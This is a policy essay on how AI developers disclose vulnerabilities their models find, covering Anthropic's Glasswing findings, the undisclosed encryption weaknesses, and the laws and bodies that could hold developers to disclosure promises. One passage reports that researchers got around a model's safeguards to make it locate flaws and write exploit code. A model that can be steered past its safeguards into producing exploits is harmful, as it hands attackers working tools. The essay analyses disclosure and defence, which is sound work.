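The two promises that developers kept best, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, each specified a subject and a date. But xAI and the companies that signed in Seoul also promised a named document by a set date, so these features cannot be enough by themselves.

A date makes a missed promise easy to see. Çelebi could report within four days that xAI was late, but nobody could say the same of OpenAI's Voice Engine, even two and a half years after the company announced it, because OpenAI never said when it would decide. Companies may avoid dates for this reason when they are unsure of the outcome. If so, dated promises would look more reliable partly because developers make them when they already expect to succeed. Anthropic, for instance, had already completed a pilot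 report when it promised its series, and it published the first full report the same day.

Outside attention has not always led developers to publish on time. Journalists and researchers watched GPT-2 closely, and OpenAI published what it had promised. They also watched xAI, which missed its date without comment and took another three months. The attention may have shortened xAI's delay, but one case isn't enough to tell.

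The Seoul commitments allow a better comparison because all 16 companies had the same deadline and instructions. Their results still differed greatly, so something about the companies must matter, such as their size, their staff or how much they wanted to comply. The White House study also supports this. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety work, scored 74% on average, while the other companies scored 41%. Membership itself may have had little to do with the difference, though, because the members are also among the largest AI developers, with more staff to write reports and more reason to protect their reputations.

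These cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often developers keep their promises. This section includes GPT-2 because it resembles Mythos Preview, and xAI because its failure made the news. Companies that published an ordinary report on time, or dropped a promise nobody remembered, would be much harder to find. The two best results are also not fully independent, because Amodei helped write the GPT-2 announcement and runs the company that publishes the risk reports. The White House and Seoul lists are fairer samples, because governments named the companies before anyone knew which would comply. But both lists mostly concern what developers say about their own models and safeguards, rather than flaws in other people's software.

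## How much must be published for a disclosure to be adequate?

A developer can meet its deadline and still publish too little. How much is enough depends on who needs the information. Someone who uses Pixread, the invented image library, only needs to know there is a new version to install. A researcher who doubts the developer's claims needs far more, some of which would also help an attacker.

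### Levels of detail

Suppose a developer has found the unchecked image width in Pixread, along with thousands of flaws in other software. It could publish as little as the total number of flaws or as much as the method its model used to find them.

| What the developer publishes | Users | Defenders, including maintainers | Researchers | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total counts | Nothing they can act on | A sense of how much repair work is coming | Trends, if the counting rules stay the same | Almost nothing |
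| The affected software and versions | Whether they need to update | Time for makers of dependent programs to prepare | A way to compare the finding with other records | A place to look |
| The cause of the flaw | A better idea of the urgency | The chance to find the same mistake in their own code | Evidence of what kinds of mistakes models find | Much of the analysis behind an attack |
| Steps to reproduce it | Little | A test of whether the patch works | Confirmation that the flaw is real | A tested starting point |
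| A working exploit | Proof that the danger is real | A test of whether their defences would stop an attack | An answer to disputes over severity | A ready means of attacking anyone who has not updated |
| The model's method or tools | Nothing immediate | A way to search their own code | The chance to repeat the search and compare models | A way to find new flaws in any software |

Every item down to the working exploit is about the Pixread flaw and becomes less dangerous as people install the patch. But the method remains useful to both attackers and defenders after every Pixread user has updated.

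One line about a flaw's cause can make a disclosure much more useful. On its November dashboard, Anthropic titles one finding "Heap-buffer-overflow in libreoffice", from which a programmer learns only that some part of a very large office suite wrote past the end of its memory. The title of another finding, in the library that handles Firefox's encrypted connections, includes the cause, which is that the code had room for 22 extensions when there were 23. A reader can then check their own code for a fixed limit that somebody forgot to raise.

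### The case for publishing more

Outsiders who see the details may reach a different conclusion from the developer. Curl's maintainers agreed that 41 of Claude's 45 reports described real problems, but accepted only five as vulnerabilities. If Anthropic had published only the total, nobody else would have known about the disagreement.

A month before Glasswing, Anthropic showed how much a company can safely publish about a search for vulnerabilities, including where it failed. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas et al., 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. The team then spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn the flaws into exploits, and succeeded with two. Both exploits worked only in a test version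 of the browser without the sandbox, which normally contains attacks.

Readers can work out from this that about one in five reports described a vulnerability, and that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Mozilla had already released fixes for most of the problems, so publishing the account put few users at risk.

Details also help people who were not part of the search. The November dashboard lists 13 CVE numbers for wolfSSL, an encryption library. Five are for failures to check whether a signature, certificate or message is genuine. That pattern gives maintainers of other encryption libraries a good place to start looking, and they could not have seen it from a total count of vulnerabilities.

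Some advice helps defenders but is of little use to attackers. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend giving a model that writes patches two automatic tests, one to check whether the original bug still occurs and another to check whether the program still works. They also list what Mozilla's staff found most useful in Anthropic's reports: a minimal test case, a detailed proof of concept and a suggested patch.

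Fairness is another reason to publish. In a restricted release, the developer and its partners have the model, the methods and the early results. A small hospital may run the same software and face the same attackers as a large partner, but it has only what the developer makes public to help it defend itself.

### The case for holding back

Publishing an exploit remains dangerous after a patch comes out, because many people who own a device containing wolfSSL don't know it is there and can't install a new version themselves. A working exploit would let people with little skill attack those devices.

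Publishing a reusable attack method creates a longer-lasting problem. A reliable way to turn patches into exploits, for example, makes every later patch more dangerous, including patches for flaws that nobody has found yet. Attackers once had to understand such a method to use it, but now they may only have to give it to a capable model.

These arguments mostly apply to different levels of detail, so there is less conflict between them than there seems. Once a patch is out and users have had time to install it, there is little reason to hide the cause of a flaw, which the patch often reveals. Outside checking rarely requires publishing an exploit, since a few independent reviewers can test it privately and report the result. The arguments do conflict over search methods, because publishing a method could help both attackers and small organisations without access to the restricted release.

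### Do the customs of software security suit AI research?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then AI governance researchers at Oxford University, argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that publishing research can help both attackers and defenders, and that which side gains more varies by field. The balance depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether it leads to a good defence that reaches the people at risk.

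One argument is that publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because the flaw is specific, the maintainer can usually repair it, and copies of the repair cost almost nothing to distribute. Attackers might also have found the flaw anyway.

AI research can expose weaknesses that nobody can patch. A better way to generate false news, for example, exploits people's willingness to believe what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing a year after OpenAI borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" for GPT-2, objected that AI researchers had taken conclusions as well as vocabulary from computer security, including the belief that openness usually helps defenders. They wanted the field to learn from a wider range of sciences and develop its own rules, but did not conclude that AI research should generally be secret.

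One reply is that secrecy achieves little if other people will soon have the same knowledge. For example, several groups reproduced GPT-2 within months. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about models whose weights anyone can download. They ask how much a release adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools. This is a good question, but Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, so it does not refute them.

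Another reply, which critics of OpenAI made in 2019, is that defenders need access to the research to build defences. This is more persuasive for GPT-2, because access to it helped people build programs that detect its text. It is harder to see what defence would follow from a general method for writing exploits, apart from repairing software faster, which defenders already know they should do.

Glasswing combines the two fields. Its findings are ordinary software flaws, so computer security's usual disclosure practices should suit them. But those practices are based on the expectation that a patch will follow, and by November Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported. The longer a flaw goes unpatched, the more it resembles the cases that worried Shevlane and Dafoe.

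It is harder to judge whether publishing a model's methods for finding flaws helps defenders or attackers more. No patch can remove the ability to search code, but defenders can search their own software with the same methods, and can do so first if they get the model first. Publishing these methods therefore favours defenders only if they have a comparable model and the staff to fix the flaws it finds. Methods for testing patches favour defenders much more clearly, while methods for building exploits favour attackers.

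### Four tests of adequacy

Standards bodies have largely settled what a public notice about a single flaw should contain. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for vulnerability disclosure, covers the following:

- an identifier, a title and the date;
- the affected products and versions;
- a description of the flaw, its possible effects and its severity;
- the remedy, such as a patch or a temporary workaround;
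- references, credit to the finder, a contact and a history of revisions.

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, gives software makers similar advice and maintains CVSS, a system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities. Neither body requires a notice to include a working exploit.

This guidance is mainly for companies announcing flaws in their own products. It was not designed for an AI developer that reports thousands of flaws in other people's software and also makes claims about its model. A notice could follow the ISO standard perfectly and leave out how many false alarms the model raised. Four tests would cover both kinds of publication:

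- A user can act on it, because it identifies the software and gives a fix or some other protection.
- An outsider can check it without relying on the developer's word.
- It includes failures, such as false alarms and unsuccessful attempts, and describes the size of the search.
- It names what the developer is withholding, explains why, and gives a date for publishing it or reviewing the decision.

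A disclosure can be justified without passing all four tests. Until a flaw has a patch, a dated hash may be all the developer can safely publish. The last test matters most then, because it lets outsiders see when a secret that was meant to be temporary has become permanent.

#### The wolfSSL flaw

The disclosure of the wolfSSL certificate flaw passes the first test for programmers who use the library. Anthropic's dashboard names wolfSSL, rates the flaw critical and describes it as "Universal ECDSA certificate forgery for arbitrary hosts" (ECDSA is a common kind of digital signature). It also gives the CVE number, which a programmer can use to find the public record and then the patch. The owner of a router that contains wolfSSL depends on the router's manufacturer to find the patch.

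Outsiders can confirm that the flaw existed by studying the fix in wolfSSL's public code. It is harder to check Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview built an exploit able to forge certificates. Neither the dashboard entry nor the May update shows how many attempts this took, what they cost or whether a person helped. In May, Anthropic promised a full technical analysis and gave a rough date for it. That analysis could provide these details, but if it has still not appeared, it is months late.

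The disclosure is adequate as a warning about wolfSSL but weak as evidence about Mythos Preview.

#### The May update

The Glasswing update of 22 May does worse on the first test. Apart from wolfSSL, it gives users little information about particular flaws. Some of this restraint was necessary because most of the reported flaws had no patch. But Anthropic also wrote that maintainers had patched 75 serious open-source flaws, and that 65 of these had public advisories. Listing those 65 would have given attackers little new information. Anthropic's ledger, published the same day, marked only 27 flaws of any severity as fixed.

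Anthropic defended its use of totals on the grounds that published flaws are a "lagging indicator" of what models can do. This is a fair reason to publish totals early, but outsiders still have no way to verify the partners' 10,000 serious flaws. Claims about Mythos Preview itself have better support. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

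For open-source software, the update passes the test on failures because it shows how many of the reviewed findings were false alarms or less serious than Claude had rated them. Anthropic used these results to estimate that the 6,202 findings Claude rated high or critical would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate assumes that unreviewed findings were as likely to be serious flaws as the reviewed ones. That is uncertain, but the update gives readers the numbers they need to question the estimate.

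For the partners' software, the update gives no comparable figures, not even the two rates behind Cloudflare's favourable comparison with human testers.

On the last test, Anthropic named what it was withholding and explained why, but gave no date. It could have promised to review the decision every three months, since that would not have revealed any security flaws.

### Weaknesses that nobody can patch quickly

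Pixread's maintainers can fix the flaw by changing a few lines of code. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is much harder to fix, because every program and device that uses the method has to switch to another, which can take years. Switching does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and advises on security, has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

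Much of today's encryption uses RSA or elliptic curves, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace them. Its main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

#### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal version of Claude had found. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while the other three support the security of lattice systems. Nobody could run the attack in practice, because it requires far more steps than there are atoms in the universe.

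Anthropic had shown the results to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing them. It said they had no practical consequences for today's security but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

This disclosure does well on the tests. Other cryptographers could read and judge the full method, and the panel assessed it within days. Anthropic published the reassuring results along with the worrying one. Users did not have to do anything new. But full publication was easy to justify here, because nobody can carry out the attack.

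Even so, the weeks before publication were confusing. Rumours spread for two weeks, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA.

#### Who holds the unpublished discoveries?

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that "American SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI.) The agencies judged that the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the affected methods.

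Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), that they hold the discoveries. According to the statement, researchers at the two companies separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported them to the US government. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

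At least one other government knows of the discoveries. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that his agency had learned of a discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He called it new and valid, but would not say which algorithms it affected or whether it involved quantum computers (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert who has criticised the secrecy, writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that Cloudflare's chief executive has also said his company received a briefing.

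#### Did anyone promise to publish them?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to publish the discoveries. In their statement, they wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and "are not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". They gave no date for reviewing this decision. They also wrote that they were consulting the government closely on what to disclose and when, so they may publish more later.

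There is no sign that the government promised publication on 2 December or afterwards. Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote on 3 December that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian thinks NIST was referring to the lattice papers rather than the secret discoveries. He says NIST also plans to release a faster timetable for retiring older encryption "soon". The timetable would help organisations plan, but it would not let anyone check the discoveries.

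The companies may not be free to decide alone how much to publish. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said the NSA was considering a right to a "first look" at significant code-breaking results. They also said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause.

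One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. If the discovery came before the pause, Anthropic had known of a weakness for about two months when the government first warned the public.

#### Is a warning without details enough?

Organisations can act on the warnings' advice to move to post-quantum cryptography sooner. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed this advice. But a company with thousands of systems has to choose which to change first, and it can't do that well without knowing which methods are weak.

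The official timetables do not show how urgent the change is. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The NCSC, which also knows of the discovery, has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. An outsider cannot tell whether the companies are moving early because the weakness is serious, because they expect their models to find more, or because they can change their systems more easily than a hospital or a power company can.

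The secrecy has also led to speculation, and Soghoian lists several guesses and hints from well-informed people. Cloudflare's chief executive advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean much less than the ordinary one. None of this is confirmed. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive networks to remove certain methods but does not claim that anyone has weakened them.

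Guesses can do harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on this kind of mathematics, fell sharply as investors tried to interpret the warnings. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush their upgrades without enough planning or testing and take down important systems. Attackers can read the same guidance as Valsorda and make the same guesses, so withholding the names may protect less than it appears to.

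But naming the affected methods would also be risky. Attackers expect any large program to have flaws, but they don't expect to find one in an encryption method that experts have studied for decades. The news that such a method has a weakness is therefore valuable in itself. The public already knows that some weakness exists, and the method's name is one of the few details left to protect. A rival with a capable model who learned the name would know exactly where to search.

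The value of that protection depends on how soon others could make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately in recent months, though they have not said whether they found the same one. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If either of these means rediscovery is likely within months, keeping the name secret will soon protect nobody, and organisations without a briefing will have lost time they could have used to change their most exposed systems. The case for withholding the method is much stronger, because those organisations can replace a weak algorithm without knowing how the attack works.

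An adequate disclosure could name the affected algorithms and key sizes, roughly describe what an attack would require, and set a date for the next statement. The companies could also publish a hash of the full results now.

Outsiders could check the central claim without seeing the method. If the attack works in practice, a cryptographer could generate a new key and give the companies only the public half. The companies could then prove the weakness by recovering the secret half. If the attack is only theoretical, this test would not work, but the panel that reviewed the lattice papers could examine the results confidentially and publish its conclusion.

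## What can hold a developer to its promise?

No law requires Anthropic to publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it. In its disclosure policy, the company only "aims" to meet that deadline, and its April promise of a public report on Glasswing was also voluntary. In American law, a promise to the general public is rarely a contract, because nobody gave anything in return for it. People who relied on a promise and lost money can sometimes sue anyway, which is probably why OpenAI's disclosure policy rules out reliance by any party. Pixread's two volunteers would struggle to win such a case, because it is hard to show what late publication cost them.

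### What the laws require

Several laws require AI developers or software makers to publish or report something. No court appears to have applied any of them to a promise like Anthropic's, so the answers in this table are inferences from what the laws cover.

| Law | In force | Is a missed 90-day report a breach? | Is an unpublished flaw a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Only if the developer put the promise in its legal framework | Only on the same condition |
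| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Probably not | Probably not |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | No | Not for the finder; a product's maker must tell the authorities if attackers are using the flaw |
| US rules on deceptive claims | Long-standing | Only if the promise misled customers or investors about something important to them | Only if a statement about it did |

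California's SB 53 comes closest to holding a developer to its promise. The law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) places its heaviest duties on developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. They must also report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

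The definitions leave out nearly everything that Anthropic promised for Glasswing. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack on Pixread's users by a criminal directing a model would not count under this part of the definition. Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and none of them covers an overdue flaw. The public would learn little even about incidents that qualify, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised totals once a year.

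The duty to report on new models seems to cover restricted releases. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's 244-page system card for Mythos Preview probably satisfied this duty, though it may have come late. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If that use counted as deployment, the report was due when it began. Anthropic could reply that the early use was mainly evaluation. The law requires developers to summarize their risk assessments, but not to disclose the flaws a model has found.

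A developer could make a promise to publish binding by writing it into its framework, because large developers that don't follow their own frameworks face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. Anthropic says its framework covers the risk that its models will help attackers, but there is no sign that the framework includes the Glasswing promises. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which separates the legal framework from the company's voluntary policies, describes Glasswing only as a way of giving partners access.

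A developer can still change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic praised this requirement, saying the law ensures that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). No similar requirement applies to the Glasswing promises.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. An inflated count of patched flaws would break this rule only if it misled people about one of those subjects. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A California State Assembly analysis lists that exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a lower maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

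The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law and has an almost identical passage about creating more transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes similar duties to report on new models and avoid false statements. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office might be able to require regular reports on security findings, depending on the extent of its powers. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, notes that the Act gives private parties no right to sue, so maintainers could not enforce it themselves.

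Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who examines how a company manages catastrophic risk would probably have no reason to count the flaws it has failed to disclose on time, but the audit might cover disclosure deadlines if the company had put them in its framework.

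The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals directly with software flaws, but its duties fall on the companies that make products. Since 11 September 2026 they have needed a working disclosure policy, and they must report a flaw that attackers are already exploiting within 24 hours, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026). If a camera company builds Pixread into its cameras and learns that attackers are using the flaw, it must tell the authorities. Anthropic, which only found the flaw, has no such duty. Pixread's volunteers are probably exempt too, because they don't sell their library. Glasswing partners that sell products in Europe do have the duty, but it requires them to report confidentially to the authorities, not to publish.

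### Claims to customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that polices deceptive business practices, generally asks whether a claim would mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. A late report on Glasswing does not fit this test well, since few people would have chosen a Claude subscription because of the report. A false claim about checking would fit better, such as the one in May, when Anthropic's ledger page wrongly implied that outside firms had validated every entry. A customer might have had grounds to complain if Anthropic had used that claim to sell its code scanner, but there is no sign that it did.

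Anthropic has also had public shareholders since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) reported. American securities law forbids false or misleading statements about anything important to investors, and shareholders can sue over them. In a fraud case, they usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement lost them money. Missing a deadline that the company meant to meet is not normally fraud, and a late report about flaws in volunteers' software is unlikely to move the share price of a $1.5 trillion company.

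Investors have more reason to care about the government. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company also told investors that export controls like those of June could recur and do it "significant reputational harm". If Anthropic falsely told shareholders that it was keeping its commitments to the government, and new controls followed, shareholders would have a much stronger case. This would help people waiting for security findings only if those commitments included publishing them.

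### The June export controls

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone.

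The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

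On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In his letter that day, he reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

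*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments from that letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. None of these requires it to publish anything.

Anthropic's own list is longer and includes early access for government testers, computing power for joint research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Two items come close to disclosure. Anthropic will show the government its reports on attackers before publishing them and take part in a new government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Neither item sets a date for telling the public. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed. A private duty to publish could therefore exist, but no public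 information suggests that it does.

A late Glasswing report would therefore not have broken any known commitment. The government could still bring back the controls, because Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that imposed the controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) questioned what appeared to be a significant new use of the law. According to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), Anthropic argued that any power to block unsafe models should be exercised through a transparent process set out in statute.

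Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls export controls a "blunt tool", and they would be especially blunt as a penalty for slow disclosure. Officials can use them to switch off a model, but that doesn't produce the missing report. In June, the controls also cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws.

Officials could use the same leverage to ask for publication, since Anthropic has strong reasons to keep them satisfied. So far they have mostly asked developers to share information with them first. The government is itself involved in deciding how much the public learns about the secret encryption discoveries.

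### Who can check from outside?

Outsiders can damage a developer's reputation by showing that it is late in publishing its findings, though they cannot fine it. To show that it is late on a particular flaw, they need to know when the developer reported the flaw, when a patch came out and when the details appeared.

CVE records usually give only the last of these dates. They are useful because a maintainer can often get one published without the finder's help, but a record may omit the date the finder sent its report, and it may not credit the finder. Counting may also become harder. *Policy Pulse* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency now appoints its own organisations to issue CVE numbers, so avoiding duplicates between the European and American branches is a practical problem.

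Independent trackers such as VulnCheck can combine CVE records with a developer's own pages. By June, VulnCheck had identified flaws that were overdue for publication. Anthropic acknowledged in November that some were late, although there is no evidence that VulnCheck's criticism prompted the acknowledgment. If Anthropic stopped updating its ledger, VulnCheck could report that the updates had stopped, but not why.

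Maintainers know exactly when a report arrived. If the 680 projects that Anthropic had contacted by November all published that date with their patches, anyone could calculate how long publication took. But a maintainer who needed five months to write a patch has little reason to publicize that, and Pixread's volunteers would draw attention to their own delay as well as Anthropic's.

The six firms that Anthropic hires see more than any other outsider, but they do not appear to have a role in judging whether Anthropic publishes on time. The public gets their verdicts through Anthropic's dashboard. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but an auditor signs a public opinion and can be sued for carelessness. The security firms do not appear to publish anything comparable. If they signed a statement each quarter of how many findings they had confirmed and how many Anthropic had yet to report,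 it would settle several of the discrepancies in Anthropic's figures.

In April, Anthropic suggested an independent body that would bring together companies and public agencies. It would have taken over large security projects, but it would not have checked whether Anthropic kept its promises.

The company came closer to proposing oversight in June. Under the plan in Anthropic (2026), developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results, and answer to a government agency with power to act. The plan covers offensive cyber operations, so the agency could examine a claim that a model is too dangerous to release. But the duty to publish applies only to the results of those tests, so it would not set a date for publishing the Pixread flaw.

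### Akrites

Akrites is the closest thing so far to the shared body that Anthropic described. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, launched it on 25 June with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The foundation describes a shared response team and a single process for coordinated disclosure, built on "confidentiality-first principles". The team is supposed to receive reports, remove duplicates, check the rest, help fix the flaws, and coordinate when everyone publishes.

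Each Akrites member lends the project one to ten engineers and pays a fee based on its membership level, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. This addresses the shortage of people who can check and repair flaws. It is unclear whether Akrites started work in September as planned.

If Anthropic and OpenAI both found the unchecked image width in Pixread, the two volunteers would, without Akrites, get two reports, one with a 90-day deadline and one with none. Akrites could combine the reports, supply an engineer to write the patch, and agree on one publication date. It would also learn how often different developers find the same flaw, which Anthropic has not published.

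Akrites would therefore hold most of the information needed to judge whether its members publish on time. But neither of its two announced missions commits it to releasing that information, and its funders include the developers it would be reporting on. Sharing responsibility could also make it harder to hold anyone accountable for a delay, because a developer could answer complaints about an overdue disclosure by saying that Akrites had set the date. A second coalition, Athena, has similar aims. SecurityWeek reported that Chainguard, a software security company, had announced it less than two weeks earlier, with many of the same members.

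Some open-source developers distrust Akrites. On the oss-security mailing list, *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Perez, 2026) quotes Eli Schwartz's complaint that Akrites would declare itself the "maintainer of last resort" and publish its own fixed version of any program whose maintainers were too slow. In a reply under the same title, Wheeler (2026) points to the official announcement, which promises that fixes will go back to each original project. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Akrites could release a fixed version and also offer the patch to the maintainers.

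A maintainer of last resort would be valuable to Pixread's users if the volunteers had disappeared. It would also weaken a developer's best excuse for missing a publication deadline, that no patch exists. If the volunteers were merely slow, they might reasonably resent a group funded by AI companies taking over repairs to their software on a timetable they had not agreed to.

### Would binding deadlines backfire?

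One objection to enforcing these promises is that developers would stop making them. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues similarly that the risk of liability for false statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

Few lawyers would advise a company to put a firm deadline in its California framework, because the possible penalty is so uncertain. In August, more than 900 flaws may have been past Anthropic's 90-day deadline. If that deadline had been a firm commitment in its framework, and a court had counted each flaw as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would have been over $900 million. But a court might well have counted them as one violation, for which the maximum is $1 million, less than a millionth of the company's value.

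The objection is a good argument against laws that punish only broken promises. Such a law could have penalized Anthropic, which set a deadline, but not OpenAI, which set none. The objection is much weaker against a duty that applies to every large developer, which a company could not escape by staying silent. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith also protects companies that make honest mistakes.

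Another objection is that a binding deadline would force developers to publish flaws before anyone could fix them. This is true of a deadline that covers every flaw, because most of the flaws Anthropic has reported have no known patch. But publishing without a patch is sometimes the safest choice left. *Policy Pulse* reports that the security firm runZero published seven flaws in FatFs, a small library used in security cameras, drones and industrial controllers, after the maintainer did not respond. Each manufacturer had to make its own fix, and publication was a way to reach manufacturers that nobody could list in advance.

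A legal duty could avoid most of this danger by requiring a developer to report on the flaws without revealing where they are. Every quarter, the developer would have to report how many flaws were past its deadline, why, and when it would next review them. SB 53 already has a similar rule for documents that a developer must publish. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer may remove material to protect public safety or trade secrets, among other reasons, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

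Even this duty could encourage a developer to report fewer flaws to maintainers, because fewer would then become overdue. To prevent this, the quarterly account would also have to include confirmed flaws that the developer had not yet reported, along with the age of the oldest.

A developer that wants people to believe its promises can bind itself by contract, without waiting for a law. Anthropic's original Glasswing agreements required partners to keep findings inside the programme, and a contract could also require Anthropic to publish. For example, the company could agree with the Linux Foundation to issue the quarterly account by a fixed date and to pay into a fund for maintainers whenever it was late.
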